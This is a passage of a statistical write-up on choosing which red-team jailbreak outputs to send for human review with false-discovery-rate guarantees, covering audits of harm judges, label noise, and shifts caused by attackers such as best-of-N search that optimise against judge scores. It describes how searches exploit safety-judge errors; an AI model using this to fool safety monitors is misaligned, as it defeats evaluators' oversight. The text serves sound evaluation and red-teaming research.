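If each candidate belongs to one family, the best list at a given cut is easy to find. It takes one candidate from each family above the cut and, if that is too few, adds others until it reaches the minimum size $K_t$. With $F_t$ families available, its value is $F_t - \lambda\max(F_t, K_t)$. If this is negative, the empty set is better, with a value of zero. For the three cuts in the queue, the values are:

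| Calibration nulls above the cut | Families available | Minimum selection | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |

The middle cut is the best, because it keeps all three families without requiring 25 candidates.

While the cut is moving, DACS needs the average of this value over all arrangements of the calibration nulls. If $t$ items are above the cut, $c$ of them calibration nulls, then a family with $T$ items has no candidates left with probability

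$$\binom{c}{T}\Big/\binom{t}{T}.$$

For the two translation items at the middle cut, with $t = 27$ and $c = 3$, this probability is 3/351, or less than 1%. Subtracting every family's probability from the number of families gives the expected number of families available. That number is enough to compute the reward when $K_t$ is at least the number of families and no arrangement makes the value negative. Otherwise DACS needs the full distribution of $F_t$. A program can compute this distribution by going through the families one at a time and tracking how many calibration nulls it has placed and how many families have lost all their candidates. This needs no random sampling or integer program, and the rest of DACS stays the same.

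The calculation becomes harder if a candidate can belong to several families, as many prompt injections do. Finding the best list is then a maximum coverage problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large pools. The team could instead estimate the rewards with Monte Carlo sampling and build the final list greedily.

Another weakness of the count is that a family counts as covered even if its only candidate turns out to be a null. A team could instead give credit for up to two candidates per family, but this would make the list longer.

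### Descriptions that keep the guarantee

The description $Z$ must treat calibration outputs and candidates alike. If $Z$ reveals which items come from the calibration set before the cut has passed them, the stopping rule is no longer a valid stopping time.

The safest option is to fix a taxonomy and a labelling model before looking at the data. The team may also fit clusters to the batch, provided it fits them to all $n+m$ texts together and the algorithm doesn't use information about which set each text came from. The team can choose the number of clusters by looking at the combined texts, as Nair and colleagues allow it to choose $\gamma$ from the similarity matrix.

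Some shortcuts break this rule. If people assign attack families to the calibration outputs while labelling them, but a model assigns families to the pool, the two sets of assignments may differ systematically. Fitting clusters only to the pool causes a similar problem, because the cluster centres will tend to be closer to the pool outputs than to the calibration outputs. An algorithm that appears to treat both sets the same way can also fail if its result depends on the order of the file and the calibration outputs come first. Shuffling the combined file beforehand fixes this.

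The team also can't run DACS with several descriptions and keep the list it likes best, since each description may lead to a different cut. These restrictions end once DACS has stopped, so the team can regroup the candidates above the cut by hand before it chooses the final list.

### No guarantee for each category

The FDR bound applies to the whole list, so the share of false discoveries within a single family can be much higher. Suppose every run's list contains 18 role-play candidates that are all real findings and two translation candidates that are both nulls. The FDP is always 2/20, so the procedure satisfies a 10% bound, but every translation candidate the reviewers read is a false alarm. They might conclude that translation attacks don't work on this model, although the judge may have picked the wrong candidates.

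The team could run CS or DACS separately in each family, for example by comparing translation candidates only with translation outputs from the calibration set. This would bound the FDR within each family, but small families may have too few labels. With four translation candidates, eight labelled translation outputs and a level of 0.1, any nonempty selection must contain at least $4/(0.1 \times 9) \approx 4.4$ candidates, which rounds up to five, so the method could never select anything. A ninth label would lower the minimum to four, but the method would still have to select all four candidates or none.

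Bounding the FDR in each family separately also doesn't guarantee the same bound for the combined list. Suppose two families contain no real findings, and each run selects something 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each family has an FDR of 10%, but the combined list contains only nulls in 19% of runs and is empty in the rest, so its FDR is 19%. Running each family at 5% would keep the combined FDR within 10% but would roughly double the minimum selection in each family.

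## An audit of judges against human labels

DACS keeps its FDR bound with any fixed judge, but a poor judge can leave it with almost nothing to select. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests how well judges recognise harmful outputs when the prompts are attacks. Its main finding is that four judges agreed with human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would. The researchers tested the judges only on outputs that another judge had already flagged, which makes the result less bleak than it sounds.

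### How the audit worked

The researchers randomly drew 100 of the 400 harmful requests, called *behaviours*, in the test set of HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. They attacked four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27B Gemma model, and Qwen-3-32B.

The five attacks differ in how they use a judge's score. GCG-REINFORCE optimises against the score directly, while Best-of-N (BoN) makes many tries and keeps the output that a judge rates as most harmful. The researchers class direct prompting, GCG and PAIR as independent of the judge, although they also describe PAIR as using feedback from a judge.

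The StrongREJECT judge scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The labellers compared each output with the original request and rated the output from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked four other judges against these labels: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

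### How many flagged outputs were false alarms

The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of their sum, 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place. This looks like a slip, since the two batches of labels add up to 6,642 and the conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives that number.

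The researchers also write that the number of outputs falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, which helps to resolve the contradiction. If the counts do fall this way, the three harmful ratings can make up at most three fifths of the total, which rules out 78%. The larger group must then be the harmless outputs, so about 78% of the labelled outputs were false alarms. This figure is provisional, because the researchers don't appear to have published a correction, and they also call the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither reading.

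The percentage also depends on the mix of attacks. The researchers made sure that every combination of attack and target had at least 105 labelled outputs, so the labelled set isn't a random sample of everything StrongREJECT flagged.

### Accuracy by attack, target and category

To compare the judges, the researchers took 2,746 of the outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each attack and target, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

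Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from the larger Gemma model. Across all judges and attacks, outputs from small models were slightly harder to judge than those from large ones. Accuracy also varied between harm categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and even more clearly between individual behaviours.

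A different threshold for calling an output harmful would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 with GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 with GCG.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. Their average scores had no clear correlation with the human ratings, and for several behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The judges share many of their errors. On outputs where the other three were all wrong, the judge with 59% overall accuracy was right only 30% of the time.

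### Why the judges look so bad

A judge can be 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the outputs it flags. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 90 of the harmless ones. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, but if people label only the 180 flagged outputs, they will measure its accuracy as 50%.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much higher accuracy on outputs chosen in other ways. On 400 outputs that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and a version of StrongREJECT that uses a prompted language model did so 89.5% of the time. A second dataset left out refusals, and only 73 of its 330 outputs were harmful. On that dataset, JADES, a judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed with people 95.2% of the time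 and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless outputs. These rates imply about 77 flagged outputs, about 10 of them false alarms.

The audit's accuracies don't measure the judges' accuracy on everything an attacker produces. They are more relevant to a red team that filters its outputs with one judge and ranks those that pass with another, since the second judge may repeat the first one's errors.

The audited judges are also old by the standards of late 2026. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models uphold research integrity, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% of outputs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. But newer evaluations still report false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that its judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*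 (2026), the judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

### Correcting attack success rates

Red-teaming studies usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one of its outputs. The audit's correction multiplies this attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful:

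$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathrm{ASR} \times \text{precision}.$$

Precision is one minus the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the flagged set. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N (BoN) had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

BoN can produce false successes even if the judge is very accurate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. An attack that makes 10,000 tries per request will get about ten false alarms on each request, so its measured ASR will be close to 100% even if the target never complies. Precision is low because of the number of tries, as the judge's error rate is the same as for any other attack.

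The correction can also lower the rate too much. If an attack has an ASR of 90% and a precision of 22%, the corrected rate is about 20%. This makes sense if each request has only one flagged output. If each has ten, and each output independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, then at least one is harmful for 92% of the flagged requests, and the corrected rate should be about 83%. Near-copies tend to be right or wrong together, so the corrected rate should usually fall between these two figures. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per behaviour. Neither calculation accounts for harmful outputs that the judge missed.

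### The two proposed datasets

The researchers propose two datasets for future work. *ReliableBench* keeps the 41 behaviours that the judges handled best. Their average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% or 53% on all 100 behaviours (the paper gives both figures). Some of this gain may come from choosing the behaviours and measuring accuracy on the same outputs, although the researchers checked that the pattern was similar across attacks and targets.

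A red team could restrict both its pool and its calibration set to behaviours that are easy to judge, but then nobody would read the outputs that judges most often get wrong.

*JudgeStressTest* contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges labeled correctly, and it is meant for testing new judges. It would make a poor calibration set because its harmless outputs are mostly ones that judges mistook for harmful. These would tend to score higher than ordinary nulls, so few candidates could outscore them.

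### What judge errors do to the selection

A weak judge reduces only power, but the audit suggests that the loss can be severe. Suppose a red team has a large pool like the audit's labelled set, with 22% real findings, and a judge with an AUROC of 0.64, the best that JailJudge achieved on Llama-3.1-8B. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a list with only 20% nulls would need a score cutoff more than five standard deviations above the average null. Fewer than one in a million of the real findings score that high, so CS and DACS would return an empty list nearly every time.

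The judge matters a great deal. Mu's second dataset also has 22% harmful outputs, but only about 13% of the outputs that JADES flagged were false alarms. A red team that gets empty lists should therefore try a better judge before it accepts a higher FDR level.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) separates validity from power in the same way. Its method estimates quantities such as averages from model annotations and some human labels. The guarantee depends on choosing at random which items people label, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many labels the method needs. In simulations, the guarantee held even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items.

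Errors that vary with the attack or the target are more serious when the calibration set and the pool contain different attacks or targets. This happens, for example, when a team labels outputs from one target and uses those labels to select outputs from the next. If the judge gives high scores to nulls in the pool more often than to nulls in the calibration set, CS and DACS will underestimate the number of false alarms.

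A shuffled batch avoids this problem even if half comes from Llama and half from Gemma, because the calibration and pool nulls then come from the same mixture.

The audit suggests that a mismatch between targets or attacks could matter but doesn't measure its effect directly. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The HarmBench classifier's drop in accuracy from 58% to 45% could come from either share. Only a change in how the judge scores harmless outputs would make the calibration nulls unrepresentative. A red team should therefore compare the scores of human-labelled nulls, rather than accuracies, across attacks and targets.

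Other studies also found that judge errors depend on the setting. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people especially poorly on outputs from two of the five targets. Two newer judges produced success rates for those two targets that differed by about 30%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, compared a judge with a human annotator under four conditions. Using the human labels instead would raise the estimated success rate by 7 percentage points in one condition and lower it by 3 in another. These differences didn't change the study's conclusions, but an FDR bound is more sensitive to judge errors because it depends on the few nulls with the highest scores.

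### Errors in the human labels

The FDR bound applies to the labels people give, even if those labels are wrong. Labeling mistakes matter if the team wants a bound on real harm, or if more careful reviewers will read the selected list.

The Labelbox workers who labeled the outputs had to pass a quiz of ten examples. To check their labels, the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with them on whether the output was harmful in 95% of cases. With so few assignments reviewed, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

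The direction of the errors makes a big difference. Among outputs above the cut, let $a$ be the share of true nulls that people mislabel as harmful, and $b$ the share of harmful outputs that they mislabel as null. If the true share of nulls is $q$, the calibration labels will show a share of $(1-a)q + b(1-q)$. In a large sample, CS places the cut where this equals $\alpha$, which gives

$$q = \frac{\alpha - b}{1-a-b}.$$

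For a level of 0.2, the true share of nulls in the selected set is then as follows:

| Nulls mislabelled as harmful ($a$) | Harmful outputs mislabelled as null ($b$) | True share of nulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 29% |
| 0% | 5% | 16% |
| 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% | Nothing selected |

Missing some harmful outputs makes the method stricter than intended. At a level of 0.1, mislabelling 5% of them would roughly halve the share of nulls on the list and could make the list much shorter. Mislabelling nulls as harmful invalidates the bound, but small error rates have only a modest effect.

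A difference in how labellers and reviewers define harm can be worse than occasional labelling mistakes. The people in the audit labelled whether the target intended to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. A rating of 3, which covers partial compliance with caveats or missing steps, also counted as harmful. Suppose a red team calibrates on such labels at a level of 0.2, but its reviewers accept only outputs that would help someone cause harm. If 30% of the outputs that count as harmful under the audit's rule are useless, the list will contain 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44% false alarms by the reviewers' standard.

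Partial compliance is a common source of disagreement. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 outputs and then settled their differences. They classed only 132 as clear refusals or clear harmful compliance, although the sample deliberately included many outputs on which automatic judges had disagreed. Human errors can also depend on the prompt. In *SciIntBench*, people agreed with each other least when the prompt hid its purpose.

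In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) studied how label errors affect CS and how to correct for them. In one simulation, they added random noise to the calibration values. Noise that averaged zero reduced power by more than 20%. Noise that pushed values upwards made more nulls look like real findings and raised the FDR well above its target.

Their method, robust conformalized selection (RCS), gives each labelled null a weight:

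$$w(x) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{null} \mid x)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{labelled null} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose people mislabel 5% of harmful outputs as null and make no other errors. An output with a 10% chance of being null then has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% chance of being labelled null. If people label it null, RCS counts it as 0.1/0.145 ≈ 0.69 of a null. It adds up these weights to estimate the number of false alarms and selects as many candidates as the FDR level allows.

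The FDR bound for RCS is weaker than the one for CS because it holds only in the limit of large calibration sets and pools, and it assumes independent draws from one distribution. The weights must be bounded, and the team must know them or estimate them accurately from separate data. In some simulations, Yu and colleagues estimated the error rates from 500 extra examples with both noisy and correct labels. A red team could get such examples by having a careful panel relabel a few hundred outputs, but it would also need good estimates of each output's chance of being harmful, which the audited judges might not provide. With RCS, a judge that ranks badly still only reduces power, but wrong probabilities can make the weights wrong and invalidate the bound.

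With these conditions met, RCS kept the FDR under control and had more power than CS in simulations by Yu and colleagues. They used calibration sets and pools of 2,000 items each, at a level of 0.1, and mislabelled up to a quarter of one class and a sixteenth of the other. CS lost much of its power even when most of the errors turned nulls into apparent findings. The formula above explains this loss, since with $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.0625$ the true share of nulls is only about 5%. At a strict level, a small $b$ outweighs a much larger $a$. RCS also selected more high earners than CS, with an FDR close to the target, from census data in which the researchers had randomly flipped some of the income labels.

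Nobody appears to have combined RCS with DACS, and the proof for DACS's e-values doesn't cover weighted counts. A simpler precaution is to have experts re-read the calibration outputs that people labelled as harmful and relabel any that are actually null. Harmful outputs mislabelled as null can stay, because they only add to the count above the cut and make the e-values smaller.

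## A pool shaped by an attacker that optimises against the judge

In a shuffled batch, the calibration nulls resemble the pool nulls however bad the judge is. This can change if a red team labels its calibration set in spring and builds its pool in autumn, with an attacker that searches for high judge scores. Nulls may then make up a larger share of the pool than of the calibration set, and the pool nulls may score higher than the calibration nulls. Choi analyses these two changes separately for CS. Ranking candidates against only the nulls corrects for a larger share of nulls, but not for nulls that score higher.

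### When nulls become more common

Let $p$ be the share of nulls in the source of the calibration set and $r$ the share in the pool. For now, suppose nulls have the same score distribution in both. A red team can easily end up with $p$ well below $r$. Its archive of labelled outputs may consist mainly of successful attacks because nobody saved the failures. Or the developers may have patched the target since the archive was collected, so the same attacks now mostly fail.

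As shown earlier, clipped CS at level $\alpha$ is the same as null-reference CS at level $\alpha(n+1)/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of calibration nulls. The FDR is at most this level times the pool's share of nulls, which now averages $r$ instead of $p$:

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{1, \frac{\alpha(n+1)}{K+1}\right\}\right] \le \min\left\{r,\; \frac{\alpha r}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^{n+1}\right)\right\}.$$

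With many calibration outputs, the bound approaches $r\min(1, \alpha/p)$. If the calibration source is 20% null ($p = 0.2$) and the pool is 80% null ($r = 0.8$), a level of 10% allows an FDR of up to 40%. The bound stays within $\alpha$ whenever $p \ge r$, so an attacker that finds a larger share of real harm than before does not push it above $\alpha$.

Choi uses a judge that gives only two scores to prove that the limit can't be improved in general. In a constructed example, such a judge flags 90% of real findings and just under 15% of nulls. The calibration source is 20% null, so flagged nulls make up 3% of it, and CS estimates that they also make up 3% of the pool. Flagged candidates make up 30% of the pool, so CS estimates that 10% of them are null and selects them all. But the pool is 80% null, so flagged nulls make up 12% of it, and the true share of nulls in the selection is 12/30,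 or 40%.

CS fails even more severely when $p$ is below $\alpha$. With enough calibration outputs, every candidate, even the lowest-scoring one, then has a clipped p-value below $\alpha$, so CS selects the whole pool. For example, a team that calibrates at a 10% level on an archive of almost entirely confirmed jailbreaks would get its entire queue back.

Choi also simulated these shifts with 999 calibration outputs, a pool of 2,000 and a level of 10%. Real findings scored an average of three standard deviations higher than nulls, and Choi grouped the judge's scores into eight bins.

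| Nulls in calibration source | Nulls in pool | Clipped CS: FDR | Clipped CS: power | Null-reference: FDR | Null-reference: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.4% | 76.1% | 4.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 30.4% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 95% | 31.9% | 79.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 80% | 80.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The null-reference version keeps the FDR below 10% in every row because its bound, $\alpha r$, doesn't depend on $p$. The bound holds for any mix of real findings and nulls in the calibration set, as long as nulls have the same score distribution in the calibration set and the pool.

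Power falls mainly because there are few calibration nulls. In the third row, the calibration set has about 200 nulls, so any selection must contain at least about 100 candidates. The pool has only about 100 real findings, and many of their scores overlap with those of the nulls. In the last row, the calibration set has only about 20 nulls, so any selection must contain at least about 950 candidates, more than twice the number of real findings.

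The loss of power was larger in a test on real molecules. Choi used a random forest to pick out soluble compounds, again with 20% nulls in the calibration source and 80% in the pool. Clipped CS had an FDR of 39.0%, close to the theoretical limit, and a power of 71.9%. The null-reference version had an FDR of 4.0% and a power of 8.0%. Clipped CS found more of the soluble compounds partly because it broke the 10% FDR bound, so some of its extra power was not available to a method that kept within the bound.

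### What the same shift does to DACS

The e-values in DACS also have $n+1$ in the numerator, so a change in the share of nulls affects them too. Neither Choi nor Nair and colleagues work out this effect. The derivation below is original.

Suppose candidate $i$ is a null and there are $K$ calibration nulls. These $K+1$ items are exchangeable if nulls look alike in the calibration set and the pool. The calibration outputs that people labelled as harmful are at the bottom of the list, so the cut passes them first. After that, the candidate's e-value is $(n+1)/(K+1)$. From this point on, the gambling argument applies to the $K+1$ nulls, and the e-value can't rise on average. If DACS stops earlier, the e-value is smaller. The candidate is a null with probability $r$, independently of $K$, so

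$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_i\,\mathbb{1}\{Y_{n+i}\le 0\}\big] \le r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n+1}{K+1}\right] = \frac{r}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^{n+1}\right) \le \frac{r}{p}.$$

The proof for self-consistent sets then shows that the FDR of DACS is at most about $\alpha r/p$. With $p = 0.2$, $r = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is again 40%.

We can check the formula by hand with one calibration output, one candidate and a cut that always passes exactly one item. If the calibration output is harmful, the cut passes it and the candidate's e-value is 2. If the calibration output is a null, a null candidate is equally likely to get 2 or 0, for an average of 1. A null candidate's average e-value is therefore $2(1-p) + p = 2-p$. Multiplying by $r$ gives $r(2-p)$, which matches the formula for $n = 1$. With $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$ the result is 1.44, above the limit of 1, so the e-value is no longer valid.

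In the constructed queue from earlier, DACS estimates two nulls among the 24 candidates at the middle cut and allows a list of ten at a level of 20%. If the calibration source was 50% null and the pool is 90% null, the expected number of nulls is up to $2 \times 0.9/0.5 = 3.6$. If all of them stay on the list of ten, the list is 36% null.

DACS can do worse than CS when $p$ is below $\alpha$. CS then selects the whole pool, so its FDR is $r$, but DACS may prune the pool and keep mostly nulls. Suppose only 4 of 99 calibration outputs are null, the level is 10%, and 40 of the 50 candidates are null. If the whole pool is above the cut, DACS can select as few as 25 candidates, all of which could be null.

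As with CS, the remedy is to replace $n+1$ with $K+1$. The e-value becomes $(K+1)/(1+c_t)$, and the derivation above then bounds the FDR by $\alpha r$. Here the correction reduces variety. If 49 of the 99 calibration outputs in the queue are null, the minimum selection at the middle cut doubles from 10 to 20. Only six of the 24 candidates there are not role-play, so the list must contain at least 14 role-play candidates.

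### When the pool's nulls score higher

Ranking against nulls only works if a null in the pool is no more likely to get a high score than a calibration null. Choi uses two measures of how far this fails. The *total-variation distance* $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that pool nulls and calibration nulls fall in the same range or set of scores. The *density ratio* $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which any score is more likely for a pool null than for a calibration null. With $k$ calibration nulls and $m_0$ nulls among $m$ candidates, null-reference CS satisfies

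$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha\,\Gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\left(\alpha + \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{L}\right) \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha\,\big(1+(k+1)\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L = \lceil m/(\alpha(k+1)) \rceil$ is the minimum selection size.

These bounds come from summing each null candidate's contribution to the FDR. If a null's score came from the same distribution as the calibration nulls, it would contribute at most $\alpha/m$. Changing to its real distribution can multiply that contribution by at most $\Gamma$. Alternatively, because any selection has at least $L$ members, one null never adds more than $1/L$ to the FDP, so the change adds at most $\varepsilon/L$ to the FDR.

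A density ratio of 2 at most doubles the FDR bound, but the bound based on total variation is much more sensitive. With 999 calibration nulls, a total variation distance of 0.0001 raises that bound by a tenth. A distance of 0.01 multiplies it by 11, so a 10% bound becomes 110%, which is useless. A red team would need tens of thousands of labels to detect distances as small as 0.0001.

Choi's molecule data show a shift of this kind. In one version, the calibration nulls came disproportionately from molecules that prefer oil to water, which the random forest could apparently identify easily as insoluble, so the nulls in the pool looked too promising by comparison. Null-reference CS had an FDR of 20.6% at a level of 10%, and clipped CS had an FDR of 61.9%, partly because the share of nulls had also changed. With the opposite bias, null-reference CS had almost no false discoveries, but its power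 fell to 0.06%.

Storey's correction, a common way to recover power, makes the problem worse. It estimates the share of nulls in the pool from the number of large p-values and relaxes the BH threshold to match. When the calibration nulls scored like the nulls in the pool, the correction raised power from 8.0% to 13.4% and kept the FDR at 6.6%. With the biased calibration nulls, the FDR was 35.6%.

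The same reasoning applies to DACS. A null-reference e-value averages at most 1 for a matching null and never exceeds $k+1$. A shift in the pool nulls can therefore raise its average to at most $\Gamma$ or $1+(k+1)\varepsilon$. But $\Gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ must now be defined on the joint distribution of the judge score and the description $Z$, because the stopping rule uses both.

This matters when an attacker invents a new attack family. Suppose one null candidate uses encoded text and no calibration null does. Its score has the same distribution as theirs, but its description identifies it as a candidate. A stopping rule could then place the cut just below this item. If the item ranks $s$th among 100 nulls, 99 of them from the calibration set, its e-value is $100/s$. Every rank is equally likely, so the average is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 5.2. The rule in DACS doesn't use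 such clues, but the proof no longer rules out an FDR several times the target.

### A few nulls above the whole calibration set

Choi constructs a case in which a very small change in the pool nearly destroys FDR control. The case has 999 calibration nulls and 2,000 candidates, 80% of them null, and the target FDR level is 10%. 98.5% of the pool's nulls have the same score distribution as the calibration nulls, and the other 1.5% outscore every calibration null.

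The minimum selection is $2000/(0.10 \times 1000) = 20$. The pool contains 24 of the high-scoring nulls on average, and at least 20 with probability 82.1%. Each has the smallest possible p-value, so BH selects them whenever there are at least 20. In this construction, the judge also ranks all the real findings below every null, so any selection consists only of nulls and the FDR is at least 82.1%.

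This is a worst case, since a judge that ranks every real finding last is unrealistic. But it shows how little we can learn from the calibration set about scores above its range. At the top of the list, null-reference CS estimates $2000/1000 = 2$ nulls, when there are about 24.

More calibration nulls normally raise power by allowing smaller selections, but here they also make it easier for a few bad candidates to trigger a selection. With 499 calibration nulls, the minimum selection size is 40, and the chance that the pool contains 40 high-scoring nulls is well below 1%. With 1,999, the minimum is 10, and the pool almost certainly contains that many. This assumes that the added calibration nulls come from the old source and still score below the high-scoring nulls in the new pool. A labelled random sample of the new pool would include some of those high-scoring nulls.

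For a large pool, Choi shows that the FDR in this construction approaches 100% once the share of high-scoring nulls exceeds $1/(\alpha r(k+1))$. This threshold is 1.25% with 999 calibration nulls, and it shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows.

### How a search for high scores produces such nulls

An attacker can find the judge's errors without understanding the judge, by making many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring output, as in best-of-N. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of selection. If $u$ is the rank of a score among ordinary outputs, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), the kept output's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$. With $N = 64$, about half of the kept outputs score as high as the top 1% of ordinary ones.

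Now suppose that the target refuses a certain request every time, so all $N$ attempts are nulls. If calibration nulls are ordinary single attempts from the same distribution, the formula implies a density ratio of $N$ for the kept null. Its chance of outscoring $k$ calibration nulls is $N/(N+k)$, because the highest of all $N+k$ scores is equally likely to be any of them. With 999 calibration nulls and a level of 10%, this gives:

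| Attempts per kept output | Chance that a kept null outscores all 999 | Density-ratio bound on the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.6% | None |
| 100 | 9.1% | None |
| 10,000 | 91% | None |

Sixteen attempts are enough to produce slightly more high-scoring nulls, on average, than in Choi's example. Best-of-N causes this mismatch only if the calibration outputs did not go through the same search. For example, a team that runs best-of-100 and then shuffles the kept outputs still has exchangeable data.

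Search can also find errors that an ordinary sample can miss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The worst output appears only 2% of the time, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score. The scoring ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it would look reliable in a small test. With 35 attempts, there is a better-than-even chance of drawing the worst output, and selection then always keeps it because it has the highest score. In a similar example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 as the number of attempts grows, then falls towards 0.10.

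Best-of-N keeps real findings if some attempts succeed and the judge ranks them above the failures. Gui and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. When the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, more attempts keep improving the result. When very large errors are more common, as with a Student-t distribution, the top score eventually becomes uninformative about quality. If errors are largest for the worst outputs, selection can do worse than random choice, even with bell-shaped errors. In one simulation of this kind, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a judge can do well on a general benchmark and fail on the outputs the search selects.

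Gui and colleagues found few such failures on real data. They tested learned scoring models on several kinds of tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 answers per prompt, and all the failures were in code generation. However, those models scored ordinary answers for quality, whereas a red team's judge scores outputs from an attacker that may be training against it.

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Mikayel Samvelyan recalls an early version of Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for varied attack prompts. The search kept the prompts whose answers an evaluator model rated most likely to be unsafe. It found real jailbreaks, but also prompts so unusual that the evaluator began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which proved harder to fool. Samvelyan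 gives no error rates, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a consistent result, with human ratings of harm staying largely flat as attacks were optimised.

### How much a few wrong scores add to the FDR

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, ask how far someone could raise the FDR by changing a few p-values. Their adversary knows which tests are null and can change $c$ of them. For the strategy they study, the added FDR is

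$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{R_c}\right],$$

where $R_c$ is the number of candidates that BH selects after the change. (The formula counts only cases with enough suitable nulls to change.) Three wrong scores in a selection of 300 add one percentage point, while three in a selection of six add 50.

The effect is therefore large when BH would otherwise select little or nothing, and negligible when many real findings stand out clearly. In simulations with 1,000 tests, 900 of them null, BH at a level of 10% has an FDR of 9% before any change. Afterwards, the FDR depended on how far the scores of real findings were from those of nulls:

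| P-values changed | No difference | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

When there is no difference, BH usually selects nothing, which keeps its FDR low. Changing one p-value can turn almost every empty selection into one containing only nulls. A stricter level makes BH more vulnerable because it leads to fewer selections.

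Chen and colleagues also tested credit card data, with 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions and conformal p-values from an outlier detector. With no p-values changed, BH flagged about 50 to 60 transactions, with an FDR of 8% or 9%. Changing one p-value raised the FDR to 10%, changing 10 raised it to 23%, and changing 20 to 31%.

A red-team attacker has less control than this adversary, since it can't see the p-values or choose which ones to change, but it may produce many more than 20 misleading outputs. The results also suggest that red teams with a weak judge and few real findings should worry most. Their situation matches the first column, where the list is normally empty, so a non-empty list deserves suspicion.

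### Why selecting for variety can make this worse

Pruning for variety is safe under exchangeability because DACS allows for every estimated null staying on the list. If the estimate is too low, this protection fails, and pruning can concentrate the extra nulls. No published experiment has measured this, so the argument rests on reasoning and constructed numbers.

In this version of Choi's pool, a good judge ranks all 400 real findings above the calibration nulls, but the pool also contains 24 nulls that outscore every calibration null. Null-reference CS at a level of 10% selects about 459 candidates, of which about 59 are null, for an FDP of 13%. Without the 24 high-scoring nulls, the FDP would be about 8%. The increase is modest because 24 nulls are few compared with 400 real findings.

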